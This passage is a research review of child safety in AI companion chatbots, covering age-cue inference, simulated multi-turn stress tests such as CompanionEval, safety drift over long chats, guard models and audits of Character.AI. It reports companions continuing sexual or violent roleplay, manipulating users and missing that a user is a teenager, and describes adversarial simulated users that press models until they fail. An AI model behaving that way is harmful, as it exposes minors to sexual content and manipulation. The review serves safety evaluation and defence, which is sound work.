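A chatbot that picks up an age cue does not always change its behaviour enough. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, wrote 500 questions that a child aged 7 to 11 might ask and put them to 13 language models in three ways: with no sign of age, with an implicit cue such as a mention of a school friend, and with an explicit instruction that the user was a child of that age. Another model scored how suitable each answer was for a child, from 1 to 5. The implicit cue raised the average score by 0.89 points, about half the 1.67-point gain from the explicit instruction. With the implicit cue, the share of answers that enabled or escalated something inappropriate fell only slightly, from 13.5% to 10.2%.

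Cues from an earlier conversation are even harder to use. For *LUCid*, Okite, Misra and colleagues (2026) built long chat histories in which a fact about the user, such as being a teenager, emerges only in an old session on an unrelated topic. They then asked the chatbot questions whose proper answer depends on that fact. In one group of 43 questions, the user is a teenager asking for help with alcohol or explicit content.

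| What the model received | Suitable answers to these questions, across four models |
|---|---|
| The question and the user's age group | 91–100% |
| The question and the session that reveals it | 26–51% |
| The question alone | 2–16% |

The models could mostly answer a teenager appropriately but often failed to infer that the user was one, even when given the relevant session. In practice, a chatbot with a long history also has to find that session. Many systems search for old text that resembles the new message, and a question about alcohol does not resemble a chat about homework. On the hardest cases, which include the age questions, a standard search placed the right session among its top five in 0.7% of attempts, compared with 2.5% expected from choosing five of the 200 sessions at random. The search did worse than chance because the researchers had filled the history with sessions that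 resembled the question, so results on ordinary histories should be less extreme. The result still supports storing an age estimate separately, so it is available whatever the next message is about.

### When the cue belongs to a character

The speakers in Zhang's dialogues ask for advice or help with studying, so a first-person remark about school normally describes the speaker. In roleplay, it may describe a pupil played by an adult. The system's binding rules exclude quoted material, and excluding lines spoken in character too would keep it from mistaking that adult for a minor. But the system would then ignore most of what users write in a roleplay, including anything a 15-year-old reveals through a character based on their own life. It would also provide no information about the pupil's age. Testing this would require pairs of dialogues in which the same cue appears once in character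 and once outside the story.

A character profile can blur the distinction further by assigning an age to "you", the role the user will play. Kieserman and colleagues had a language model label this age separately from the age of the chatbot's character. They checked the labels for 149 profiles and found no mistakes about the character's age, including whether the profile stated one. This suggests that a stated age is easy to read, though at the rates in the full sample, only about 30 of those profiles would have stated one. The team told the model not to infer ages, so the check did not test inference on profiles that leave the age unstated, which are the large majority.

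Asking a character its age is less reliable than reading its profile. Kieserman's team created 40 chatbots whose profiles each stated a single age and asked each one how old it was. Of these, 39 answered correctly and one refused. The team then made 50 chatbots with contradictory ages in different parts of their profiles, and these answered inconsistently. The more ages a profile contained, the more likely the chatbot was to give an age that wasn't in it.

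The closest test of inferring an unstated character age comes from novels. To help choose voices for audiobook characters, *S-VoCAL* (Berthe-Pardo, Michel and colleagues, 2026) sorted 359 characters into children, teenagers, adults and seniors. Its system collected the ten passages about each character that seemed most relevant to age and asked a language model for the category. Two small models reached F1 scores of 0.78 and 0.80, weighted by category size, compared with 0.66 for answering "adult" every time.

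Those scores probably overstate how well the method would work on a new roleplay story, because the novels are classics published before 1940 that the models may have memorised during training. Human annotators also had trouble identifying teenagers, the category that matters most here. Their agreement, measured as F1, was 0.90 for adults but only 0.44 for teenagers, of whom there were just ten. A second, more lenient score gives 80% credit for choosing a neighbouring category. Mistaking a teenager for an adult is a small error when choosing an audiobook voice, but in a filter it lets a prohibited scene continue.

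### When users misstate their age

Research on false ages grew partly out of the study of grooming, where the usual concern is an adult posing as a child. *Machine learning to detect online grooming* describes a classifier that first separates apparent children from adults and then looks for impostors among the children. It was hard to tell ordinary adults from children but easy to spot adults pretending to be children, perhaps because they exaggerate. This is another reason to doubt that a detector trained on decoys has learned how children write.

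*Fake it till you make it* (2017) built classifiers to find people lying about their age or gender on an adult social network, and noted that younger users may claim to be older to get past age filters. The classifiers relied on differences in how age groups behaved on the site, so they provide only indirect evidence of what a chat would reveal about a user's age.

A user who invents a job could exploit the rule that settled adult responsibilities count as strong evidence of adulthood. Zhang's dialogues probably contain few such users, because automatic checks confirmed that each speaker's age matched their stage of life. A bare claim to be an adult deserves much less weight than such responsibilities. On a service that requires users to be at least 18, minors and adults have all made that claim when signing up, so repeating it in the chat should barely change the estimate of the user's age.

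## Simulated companion chats: how failures grow with length

Recognising that a user is a minor doesn't protect them if the companion drifts into sexual content later in the chat. Researchers can't put children into unsafe conversations to see when that happens, so they simulate the users. In the usual design, one language model plays a user with a set background, a second plays the companion, and a third, the judge, labels the transcript safe or unsafe. Researchers can run thousands of these chats at whatever length they choose. The weakness is that a real teenager might behave quite differently from a simulated user following instructions.

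### CompanionEval

Liao and colleagues built CompanionEval, a test with 100 settings for each of 13 kinds of harm. Each setting combines a user profile, a companion character suited to that user, and a two-sentence scenario aimed at one harmful behaviour. Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user, and each of ten models played the companion. The companion model saw only its character card and the chat, so it wasn't told which behaviour was being tested. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the transcripts, and its labels agreed almost perfectly with human labels on 390 of them (Cohen's kappa of 0.95).

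The team ran all 1,300 settings at lengths of one, three, five and seven exchanges, where an exchange is a user message and its reply. They ran new conversations for each length. The table shows the share of chats that the judge labelled unsafe for five of the ten models, and the average across all ten.

| Companion model | 1 exchange | 3 exchanges | 5 exchanges | 7 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
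| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.2% | 3.5% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.5% | 7.0% | 8.2% | 8.1% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2.6% | 10.3% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.9% | 35.1% | 44.1% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.0% | 40.5% | 51.3% | 57.9% |
| Average of ten | 9.8% | 19.7% | 25.1% | 28.1% |

The choice of model affected the failure rate more than the length of the chat did. In seven-exchange chats, Qwen3-32B failed most often and GPT-5.6 Luna least often. Even in single-exchange chats, Qwen3-32B failed four times as often as GPT-5.6 Luna did in seven-exchange chats.

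These rates cover much more than sexual content. One of the 13 harms is infidelity, in which the companion says it loves someone other than the user, and it accounts for more than half of GPT-5.6 Luna's failures.

Sexual misconduct, the category that includes minors, covers seven behaviours, among them unwanted advances, continuing after a refusal, and producing explicit material of any kind. In one published example, Qwen3-32B failed for agreeing to help an adult write an explicit scene between two adult characters, which a service for adults might allow. The five safest models had an average failure rate of 6.4% across a group of nine categories that includes sexual misconduct, and 9.5% across four categories of relationship harm, such as manipulation and infidelity.

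The results by category are averages over all four lengths, so they don't show whether sexual misconduct became more common as chats grew longer. They also provide little evidence about minors, because only about 14 of the 100 settings test each of the seven behaviours if the settings are spread evenly. Gemini's safety filter cut short 819 of the 52,000 chats, and the team excluded these from the results. The filter stopped 111 chats at one exchange and 262 at seven. Sexual scenes involving minors seem likely to be among the excluded chats, which would leave the least evidence about the harm most relevant to this report.

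### More chances to fail

A companion that sends seven replies has seven chances to fail, so the share of unsafe chats would rise with length even if its behaviour never changed. If every reply carries the same independent risk, this exposure effect follows the same formula as the random alarms in the grooming tests. Drift is a change in the companion's behaviour, in which the earlier conversation makes the next reply riskier.

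With the risk set to the 9.8% observed in single exchanges, the formula predicts 27% at three exchanges, 40% at five and 51% at seven. The observed rates were 20%, 25% and 28%, a much smaller rise than constant risk would produce. Giving each model its own constant risk lowers the average prediction at seven exchanges to 44%, still far above the observed 28%. Only MiniMax-M3 failed more often than predicted, at 18.5% against 17.0%, and chance could explain a gap that small.

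Liao and colleagues also looked at when the unsafe seven-exchange chats first went wrong. Only 16% did so at the first reply, and 44% after the third. This doesn't necessarily indicate drift, because a constant risk of 4.6% per reply would also make 28% of chats unsafe by the seventh exchange and put the same 16% of first failures at the first reply. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published shares.

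| Reply | First failures observed | First failures expected from constant risk | Observed risk per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 4.6% |
| 2–3 | 40% | 31% | 6.1% |
| 4–5 | 28% | 28% | 4.7% |
| 6–7 | 16% | 25% | 3.0% |

The last column shows the hazard, the probability that a chat fails at a given reply if it has not failed before. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) uses the same measure to study how long a model sticks to a correct answer while a user keeps challenging it. In CompanionEval, the hazard rises a little after the first reply and then falls below its starting level.

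Companions failed at the first reply in 9.8% of single-exchange chats but in only 4.6% of seven-exchange chats, even though their instructions didn't mention the length of the chat. Perhaps the judge cites the most blatant reply in a long transcript rather than a milder one at the start. If so, the failures came even earlier than the table suggests.

The hazard can fall even when individual chats drift, because the chats most likely to fail drop out first. Suppose a fifth of chats carry a 20% risk per reply and the rest carry 1%. The average risk at the first reply is 4.8%. By the seventh, about three quarters of the risky chats have already failed, and the average risk among the remaining chats is 2.2%, although no chat has become safer. This effect could hide a modest increase in risk within each chat. CompanionEval therefore gives no evidence of drift but can't rule it out.

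Longer roleplays have more chances to produce an unsafe reply, even if the risk per reply stays constant. If each reply had a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, 14% of chats with 150 replies would contain at least one unsafe reply. Whether the risk stays constant or rises because of the earlier conversation matters more for choosing a detector. With constant risk, it makes sense to check every reply equally carefully. If the earlier conversation raises the risk, a conversation-level classifier may be able to detect warning signs before the first unsafe reply.

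### A user who is told to press

CompanionEval instructs its simulated user to steer the chat towards the behaviour under test and to keep pressing when the companion deflects. In a trial with 130 settings and three companions, 5.1% of chats were unsafe when GPT-4o mini played the user and 18.7% when Gemini 3.8 Flash did. Liao's team chose Gemini because it exposed the most failures. That makes sense for a stress test and for collecting training examples for CompanionGuard, but 28% is therefore not an estimate of how often ordinary companion chats go wrong.

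The design also leaves out two situations that matter in roleplay. Because the simulated user presses from the first message, the test doesn't cover conversations with a long innocent opening, like the first 90 turns of the running example. It also provides little evidence about companions that introduce sexual content unasked, as many Replika users reported.

### What single prompts can reveal

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested child safety with 500 single-turn prompts. In four of the twelve risk categories, the prompt comes from a child, for example one who has become dependent on a chatbot. In the other eight, someone wants help deceiving, tracking or manipulating a child. The prompts cover early stages of harm and exclude requests to sexualize minors. Three language models judged the replies and agreed with parents about as well as parents agreed with each other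 (kappa of 0.55 and 0.53, respectively).

Failure rates ranged from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for GPT-5.4. The newer GPT-5.5 did much better than GPT-5.4 overall but still failed 47% of the prompts in one of the two grooming categories. A single message is enough to expose large differences between models. But because the test contains no harmless prompts, a program that refused everything would get a nearly perfect score.

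Each CAREBench prompt contains all of its risk in one message, so the benchmark can't test whether a model would connect a school timetable at turn 12 with a romance at turn 90, or whether it would keep refusing when the user asks again. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that single prompts miss risk that emerges gradually.

CompanionEval suggests that conversation length has little effect on how most models rank. Its rankings of ten companions after one exchange and after seven have a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 means the same order. The main exception is MiniMax-M3, which fell from second safest after one exchange to fifth after seven. By then it failed about twice as often as the three models that had overtaken it. A single-exchange test would have made MiniMax-M3 look safer than it was.

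### Longer simulations

*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested the live Replika app with simulated users. The nine personas had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder, or belonged to the misogynistic "incel" subculture. Each began with 40 getting-acquainted exchanges, because companion apps may treat a new account differently, and then went through a series of scenarios of up to 15 turns. A second model checked that each message fitted the persona before it was sent to Replika.

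GPT-5 labelled 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies harmful. The share was 48.6% in a risky sexual roleplay scenario, where Replika sometimes continued violent scenes, but only 2.1% in a roleplay about sexual consent. Both scenarios came after the persona-specific ones, so a long shared history alone cannot explain the high rate in the risky roleplay. The rate also depended heavily on the user's latest message. It was 66% after a persona stated a risky intention, compared with 14% after a persona expressed a harmful belief. When the researchers repeated the procedure on Character.AI, 35.7% of replies were harmful.

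These rates are per reply, so longer chats do not raise them simply by containing more replies, as they do CompanionEval's per-chat rates. They are still rough estimates. GPT-5's safety labels matched human labels in 86.8% of 250 checked exchanges, but labelling every reply harmless would match in about 85% if about 15% of replies are harmful. None of the five groups is made up of children, and Juneja and Lomidze acknowledge that such personas simplify real people.

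Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, simulated 30 days of companionship for users aged 3 to 29, with up to seven exchanges a day, or up to 210 in all. Each evening the system updated the user's psychological state based on that day's chat. Each morning the companion received three relevant memories of earlier days. GPT-4.1 scored every day from 0 to 4 for one of 24 risks, such as emotional dependence or, for adolescents, poor boundaries around intimacy.

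The main measure was the share of simulations whose running average score was at least as high as on day 1. Across the six companion models, this share fell from 100% on day 1 to an average of 47% on day 30, and changed little after day 20. Shen and colleagues conclude that a stable estimate of risk takes about 140 exchanges, and that short tests are most misleading for adolescents.

But this measure would fall even if the companions never changed. If each simulation's daily scores varied randomly around a fixed level, about half the simulations would start above their long-term average and later drop below their day-1 score. The share would end near 50%, or lower if most scores were close to the maximum. A result of 47% is therefore very weak evidence that safety declined, and the levelling-off after day 20 may only reflect how long a running average takes to settle.

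Another finding does not depend on that measure. All six models scored lower on intimacy boundaries for adolescents when the user was moderately vulnerable and tested limits indirectly than when the user was either highly vulnerable or less vulnerable. This fits the idea that models react to obvious signs of trouble but miss faint ones. However, each level of vulnerability had only one persona for this risk, so the result may be due to that persona rather than its level of vulnerability.

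### Separating pressure from length

A better test of drift scores every reply, including those after the first failure. If the risk per reply were constant, the share of safe replies would stay level as the chat grew longer. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, ran this test up to message 101. They had a simulated user pursue one harmful aim throughout, with the same model playing both the user and the assistant. They tested three open models on two non-sexual topics, and a guard model labelled every reply.

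| Topic | Safe replies at the start | At message 11 | At message 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised medical advice | 85–100% | 38–46% | 15–28% |
| Weapons | 100% | 52–61% | 36–44% |

Exposure can't produce this fall. Stronger pressure doesn't seem to explain it either, because the guard model labelled more of the user's messages safe as the chats went on, while the replies got worse. Salmani and Lewis point out that some of those messages may only have looked harmless out of context. Even so, the results suggest that the earlier conversation affects how the model answers.

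The averages do not show whether each chat deteriorated gradually. They could also decline smoothly if each chat turned unsafe suddenly, at different points, and stayed unsafe. This would reconcile the result with CompanionEval, whose failure rate counts each failed chat once, however many times it fails. If failures do persist, a detector should continue to treat a chat as higher risk after the first unsafe reply instead of assessing the next message in isolation.

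Most of the decline came early. Averaged over models and topics, the share of safe replies fell by 47 percentage points by message 11 and by another 19 over the next 90 messages. CompanionEval's seven exchanges (14 messages) may therefore be long enough to capture much of the effect of persistent pressure. In a real roleplay, though, the pressure may begin only after a hundred ordinary messages, and a test in which the user presses from the start can't measure their effect.

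Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, tested the effect of conversation length without the pressure. They had seven models play fictional characters through more than 100 exchanges of interview questions or everyday requests, and inserted the same safety questions at ten points from beginning to end. At first, the models complied with harmful requests more often when playing a character than when not. As the conversations grew longer, they refused more of these requests and behaved more as they did without a character. After the interviews, they also refused more hard negatives (harmless requests that resemble harmful ones).

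Length alone did not make these models less safe, probably because they gradually fell out of character. A companion service that stores memories to keep its characters consistent may prevent this and so lose the gain in safety. The safety questions were also abrupt requests unrelated to the conversation, whereas sexualized drift continues a story already under way. A more realistic test would include a school timetable early in a roleplay, continue the story for 10, 100 or 300 turns, and then introduce the same romantic step each time. Running the same chats without the timetable would show whether the companion still took account of the age cue, but none of these studies made that comparison.

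## Guard models tested on companion conversations

When a companion can't be relied on to stay safe, the operator can have a guard model check each reply before the user sees it. To catch harm that depends on earlier turns, the guard has to receive those turns and use them. The best-known guards, including Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, are general-purpose filters for categories such as violence, hate speech and sexual content.

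Some of these guards can perform well when given a long transcript. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports tests of guards on whole conversations. On synthetic dialogues, Qwen3Guard and a small version of Llama Guard 3 both had an AUC close to 1. On dialogues written by people, Qwen3Guard stayed at 0.997, but Llama Guard fell to 0.695.

Llama Guard misses harm more often than it raises false alarms. In *Lattice*, Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues (2026) ran its 8-billion-parameter version on 652 conversations between users and AI assistants, half of them harmful. Its precision was 98%, but its recall was 50%.

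### How CompanionGuard learns where a chat turns unsafe

Liao and colleagues trained CompanionGuard on the simulated chats in which a companion had failed. The judge model had marked the replies that showed the failure in each chat, and the team took the earliest one as the point where the chat turned unsafe. They labelled the dialogue up to and including that reply "unsafe" and the dialogue up to the companion's previous reply "safe". They discarded the rest of the chat.

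If a companion deflects the user twice and gives in at its third reply, the safe example ends with the second reply and the unsafe example with the third. The two examples have the same characters and story and differ only in the user's last message and the companion's answer, so the guard can't separate them by topic. If a companion gives in at its first reply, the chat supplies only an unsafe example.

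This method produced 10,561 unsafe examples and 7,142 safe ones, which implies that about a third of the chats failed at the first reply. The team used 16,846 examples to retrain Llama Guard 3 and kept 857 for testing.

The labels train the guard to recognise the first unsafe reply, but also to treat the build-up to it as safe. A guard that learned them perfectly would flag nothing before that reply. This is soon enough to replace the reply before the user reads it, but in the running example the guard would flag the story only when it turns sexual at turn 180, not when romance first appears at turn 90. CompanionGuard was also trained on chats of at most seven exchanges, so its training included no age cues from a hundred turns earlier.

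### CompanionGuard against general models

Liao's team compared CompanionGuard with three general language models and three existing guards. Each system judged the latest reply in context and sorted unsafe replies into the 13 kinds of harm. The main measure was macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the 13 harms and for "safe", so a rare harm counts as much as a common one.

All the systems in this table have the same written policy. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and F1 scores, and Claude Sonnet 5's counts are approximate.

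| System | Macro-F1 | Unsafe dialogues caught, of 528 | Safe dialogues flagged, of 329 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompanionGuard | 68.3 | 390 (74%) | 89 (27%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2 | 433 (82%) | 145 (44%) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.9 | 498 (94%) | 241 (73%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.4 | 375 (71%) | 118 (36%) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 37.4 | 244 (46%) | 62 (19%) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.2 | 82 (16%) | 11 (3%) |
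| Qwen3Guard | 5.2 | 160 (30%) | 45 (14%) |

The existing guards missed more than half of the unsafe dialogues even though they could read every earlier turn, so missing context can't explain their failures. They failed partly because they were built to detect other harms. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard scored zero on all four kinds of relationship harm, which include manipulation and infidelity. Both caught fewer unsafe dialogues with a written companion policy than with their own policies. Only gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model designed to apply whatever policy it receives, improved with the companion policy.

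CompanionGuard's lead is smaller when systems only have to judge whether a reply is safe. Its F1 on that task is 77.5, slightly below GPT-5.6 Luna's 78.6 and Claude Sonnet 5's 78.3. But most of the test dialogues are unsafe, so labelling every one unsafe would score 76.2. The gap between the two percentages in each row is a better guide, since it would be zero for a system that guessed. CompanionGuard leads on this measure with a gap of 47 points, compared with 38 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 21 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

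On sexual misconduct, the category that includes minors and matters most here, Claude Sonnet 5 did better than CompanionGuard despite CompanionGuard's specialised training, with an F1 of 76.2 against 63.6. The other systems scored between 0 and 50. The test contains about 40 unsafe dialogues per category on average, so a few cases could account for much of the gap between the top two. Claude Sonnet 5 may also have had an advantage because its own verdicts supplied the labels.

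Every safe dialogue in this test comes from a chat that turned unsafe at the next reply, so flagging one counts as a false alarm but might be a useful early warning. Some of these dialogues may also contain a milder unsafe reply that the judge did not cite. The test has no chats that stayed safe to the end, so it can't show how often any of these systems would interrupt an ordinary conversation.

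In an ablation described in an appendix, Liao's team trained a second guard on the same number of examples, but used complete chats instead of chats cut at the first unsafe reply. The second guard caught 424 of the 528 unsafe dialogues, 34 more than CompanionGuard. It also flagged 151 of the 329 safe ones, 62 more, for a false-positive rate of 45.9% compared with 27.1%. Its macro-F1 was only a point lower. Both guards received the earlier turns as input, so the ablation measures the effect of precise labels, not context. An's team found a similar benefit from labelling each turn of a grooming chat separately.

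### Scores on real companion chats

Two datasets, AICompanionBench and CompanionHarm, show how well these results carry over to real conversations. Both consist of Replika chats that users shared on Reddit. Their labels come from *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024), which derived its categories of harm from 35,390 excerpts of Replika conversations. CompanionEval uses the same categories.

*AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) uses screenshots posted on Reddit's Replika forum between January 2021 and January 2026. The researchers used software to convert the screenshots to text, which gave them 43,851 snippets from 7,074 users. They ran up to six language models on each snippet and selected 2,295 from those that at least four models had called unsafe. Ren reviewed these and removed the unusable ones, leaving 2,123. A trained annotator then labelled the rest, and the final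 count was 1,658 unsafe and 465 safe.

The annotator's first labels agreed only moderately with the majority vote of 20 language models (Cohen's kappa of 0.59). The annotator revised the labels after seeing the models' answers. Ren's team tested the same 20 models against the final labels, so the published accuracies are probably somewhat too high.

Each model read a whole snippet at a time. Snippets averaged seven messages and never exceeded 50. The best model, GPT-4o, chose the correct label out of nine for 86% of the snippets, and the worst, Llama 3 8B, did so for 26%. Sexual behaviour was one of the easiest categories. Only one of the 20 models had a precision below 80% on it, whereas all of them were below 80% on manipulation.

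False-positive rates ranged from 3% for a small Qwen model to 90% for Mistral Medium 3. Some models mistook a violent scene in a harmless roleplay for real aggression. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary chats, because at least four of the six screening models had already flagged every safe snippet. The rates are also hard to reconcile with that selection. It implies an average of at least 67% across the six screening models, but their published rates average 45%.

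For detecting sexualized drift, the dataset has two larger limitations. First, a snippet contains only what the user chose to post, so the annotator and the models could miss an earlier age cue, such as the user mentioning a school timetable the day before. Second, the sexual category includes unwanted advances, sexual conversations with minors, and sexual chat that the user enjoyed, so a detector could get a perfect score without distinguishing permitted roleplay between adults from roleplay with a child.

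CompanionHarm contains 1,391 dialogues, 971 safe and 420 unsafe, and uses the same 13 harm categories as CompanionEval. Liao's team ran CompanionGuard on both datasets without further training. Recall in this table is calculated from the published scores, which give only a range for AICompanionBench.

| Test | Share unsafe | Macro-F1 | F1 for safe or unsafe | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated chats | 62% | 68.3 | 77.5 | 74% |
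| AICompanionBench | 78% | 41.5 | 59.3 | 42–54% |
| CompanionHarm | 30% | 19.1 | 42.0 | 32% |

The F1 scores in these rows are not strictly comparable, because F1 depends on the share of unsafe cases. Recall, which does not depend on that share, fell from 74% to 32%. On CompanionHarm, CompanionGuard caught 133 of the 420 unsafe dialogues and wrongly flagged 81 of the 971 safe ones. Its accuracy was 73.5%, while labelling everything safe would have given 69.8%.

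The training still helped. On CompanionHarm, the original Llama Guard with the same policy caught only 71 unsafe dialogues, though it wrongly flagged only 26 safe ones. On AICompanionBench, its F1 was 30.4, about half of CompanionGuard's.

One likely reason for the drop is that the simulated users pushed for one particular harm from the start, while a screenshot often begins mid-conversation and may show no such pressure. Differences in labelling probably contribute too. AICompanionBench, for example, counts enjoyable sexual chat as harmful. Whatever the reasons, a score on simulated chats is a poor estimate of how a guard will perform on a live service.

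### Measuring the emotional direction of a reply

GAUGE, introduced in *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (Park, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025), uses a different signal. It is designed to detect chatbots that make a child's distress worse without using alarming words, for example by sympathetically agreeing that things are hopeless.

A language model writes a reply piece by piece, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible continuation. GAUGE reads the probabilities of a fixed list of emotion words, whether or not the model goes on to use any of them. It averages their logarithms over the reply, which gives a list of numbers z. Beforehand, the team calculated a reference list λ from labelled dialogues, moving λ towards the pattern in harmful dialogues and away from the pattern in safe ones. The score for a new reply is

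risk shift = cos(λ, z)

The first score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. The second score measures how far the emotion words are above their usual level. The calculation adds only 2–3% to the running time because the model already produces these probabilities. But an operator needs access to them, which companies that sell a model as an online service may not provide.

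The best version of GAUGE had an AUC of 0.67 on the parts of DiaSafety that concern emotional and mental-health risks, compared with 0.59 for Llama Guard 3. DiaSafety is a collection of dialogues between people and chatbots. GAUGE's F1 was also much higher, at 0.64 against 0.36, but a hate-speech filter that ranked dialogues no better than chance had an F1 of 0.63. F1 is therefore less informative here than AUC, which shows a modest improvement.

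The second test used MinorBench, a set of prompts about content unsuitable for children. GAUGE let through 18 of 299 prompts and Llama Guard let through 291. Like the CAREBench test, this one included no harmless prompts, so it could not measure false alarms.

Neither test covered sexualized drift, and GAUGE may not be well suited to detecting it. Park and colleagues note that GAUGE can misclassify a comforting reply as harmful because both kinds of reply make sad words likely. A story that turns sexual may stay affectionate and cheerful, with no change in emotion for GAUGE to detect. The model generates each reply with the earlier dialogue as input, but GAUGE scores each reply separately and does not combine scores across replies, so a series of small shifts would not add up.

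### Keeping a profile of the user

*SaplingGuard* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard that stores facts about an adolescent user separately from the dialogue. It works in three steps, each performed by a language model. The first step updates a profile with lasting facts, such as age, school level and family situation, and passing ones, such as the current topic and mood. Each lasting fact has a confidence score, and a new value replaces the old one only if its score is higher. The model gives what the user has stated priority over what it can infer, and leaves a field unknown if there is no evidence.

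The second step searches a list of 36 risks for those that match the message and the profile, then judges which apply. A risk that applied earlier remains a candidate for the rest of the conversation, but the model checks it again at every turn. If a risk applies, the third step rewrites the user's message before the chatbot receives it and adds advice on how to answer safely.

This design keeps a lasting record, which a detector needs when an age cue appeared many messages earlier. It also prevents a later weak cue from overriding a fact recorded with high confidence. That could protect a high-confidence age estimate whether it is correct or wrong.

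The tests covered seven risks: risky behaviour, negative emotions, stereotypes, body image, sexual innuendo, academic pressure and family conflict. Each of the 276 dialogues had three user turns, from a harmless opening to a question that invited the chatbot to approve of something harmful. Across nine chatbots, SaplingGuard reduced the share of harmful replies from 17.1% to 5.3%. At the third turn, it reduced the share from 23.2% to 5.2%.

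The guard was given a profile of an adolescent user at the start of each test, so it never had to infer the user's age from clues such as a timetable. No test included an adult user, so the results don't show how often the guard would mistake adults for teenagers, or how that mistake would affect conversations they were entitled to have.

### The same detector with and without context

In *HRGuard*, Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026) studied chatbots that help a user manipulate another person, and built a guard that reads the transcript and keeps a running risk score. Without any guard, four chatbots gave harmful help in 41% of conversations on average. Checking each turn separately with ShieldGemma, Qwen3Guard or Llama Guard reduced this to 40%, 39% and 27%, respectively. HRGuard reduced it to 2%. This comparison can't isolate the value of context, because the guards also differ in training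 and policy.

But HRGuard also had rules written for exactly this harm, and the researchers told it whether each user was the manipulator or the victim. When it treated all users alike, it wrongly blocked 5% to 8% of victims in tests with two of the chatbots. The 41% is also uncertain. GPT-4o mini judged one chatbot harmful in 37% of conversations, while another judge's figure for the same chatbot was 4.5%.

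A test within HRGuard is more informative about running scores. The guard updates its total by the formula

c(t) = max(0, 0.85 × c(t−1) + r(t))

where r(t) is the risk of the current turn. It raises an alarm if one turn scores at least 5 or the total reaches 6. Three turns that score 3 each would give totals of 3, 5.55 and 7.72, so the alarm would come at the third. The researchers tried the guard with only the single-turn rule and with only the running total, and both versions raised alarms about as often as the full guard.

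Running scores could still be useful for detecting slow drift despite that result. The conversations had only five user turns, and the first alarm usually came by the second, so scores had little time to accumulate. Each turn's score also reflected the earlier transcript. For age cues, though, a running total that shrinks by 15% each turn would be a poor choice, because an old score loses half its weight in just over four turns. A timetable mentioned at turn 12 would have almost no weight by turn 90.

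A few experiments do vary what a single detector receives. Cook's team did this for human offenders' chats, comparing one message with five. The others concern attacks on AI systems or adolescents' conversations:

- *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) compared each user message alone with the user's accumulated messages, in conversations that included attempts to defeat a model's safety rules. The history reduced false alarms on harmless conversations from 51% to 22%, and missed attacks from 6.3% to 4.2%.
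- *AgentHazard* (2026) gave guards harmful computer tasks divided into harmless-looking steps. Llama Guard 3 detected 4% of the tasks from the first step and 27% from all the steps. The smallest Qwen3Guard went from 2% to 17%.
- The SaplingGuard study compared searching for risks with the latest message alone and with the message plus the user's profile. The share of searches that found the right risk rose from 50.8% to 63.7%.

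All three found that more information helped, but they measured different things. The false-alarm result is the most relevant to roleplay, since it suggests that context can help guards recognize harmless conversations as well as harmful ones. *AgentHazard* tested only harmful tasks, so a guard that simply became more likely to flag any long text would also have scored better. Even when given every step, the best guard missed almost three quarters of the harmful tasks.

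The SaplingGuard comparison is the closest in subject, but the profile helped little with sexual innuendo. It raised the share of correct searches by only 3.8 percentage points for innuendo, compared with 23.3 points for stereotypes. At the third turn, the gain for innuendo was 1.0 point. The profile probably added little because the innuendo was already visible in the message. It might matter far more in a test where identical romantic messages were acceptable from an adult but not from a child.

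The profile had a clearer effect on the chatbot's final replies. With one chatbot, removing the profile raised the share of harmful replies from 5.3% to 6.6% overall and from 3.9% to 7.6% at the third turn. These figures combine all seven risks.

None of these experiments tests a detector on a message alone and then with the full conversation, in cases that combine age cues with sexualized drift. Most of the companion datasets could not support such a test because their labels don't separate sexual content involving minors from sexual content involving adults. AICompanionBench and CompanionEval each put both in one category. Deng and colleagues, in their study of roleplay companions, merged OpenAI's separate moderation categories for sexual content and sexual content involving minors. *YouthSafe* (2025) describes a guard for young people's chats that reads a whole chat log and labels the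 user and the AI separately, which would help show whether the drift came from the user or the AI. It would still need examples in which the age cue and the sexual content are far apart in the conversation.

The test that companion models need would also suit guard models. It uses pairs of long roleplays that differ only in an early age cue. A filter that checks one message at a time could not tell the endings of any pair apart, because the endings are identical. It is not known how many pairs a guard would tell apart if it read the whole conversation, or how that number would change as the cue moved from ten turns back to two hundred.

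## Audits of live AI products and what their operators disclose

A guard model is only one part of a product. The operator also decides how to estimate a user's age, what to do when a filter fires, and whether anything carries over to the next message or the next day. Outsiders can test how these parts work together only by using the product, so adult researchers open accounts with a child's age and write as a child might. Three such audits in 2025 and 2026 covered Character.AI and ChatGPT.

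### Children's accounts on Character.AI

The audit with the most roleplay is *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), which the child-safety group ParentsTogether Action carried out with Heat Initiative. Adult researchers set up accounts for five invented children aged 12 to 15. Four accounts gave the child's correct age. The 12-year-old's account gave her age as 13, the minimum Character.AI allowed, but the researcher playing her told each chatbot she was 12.

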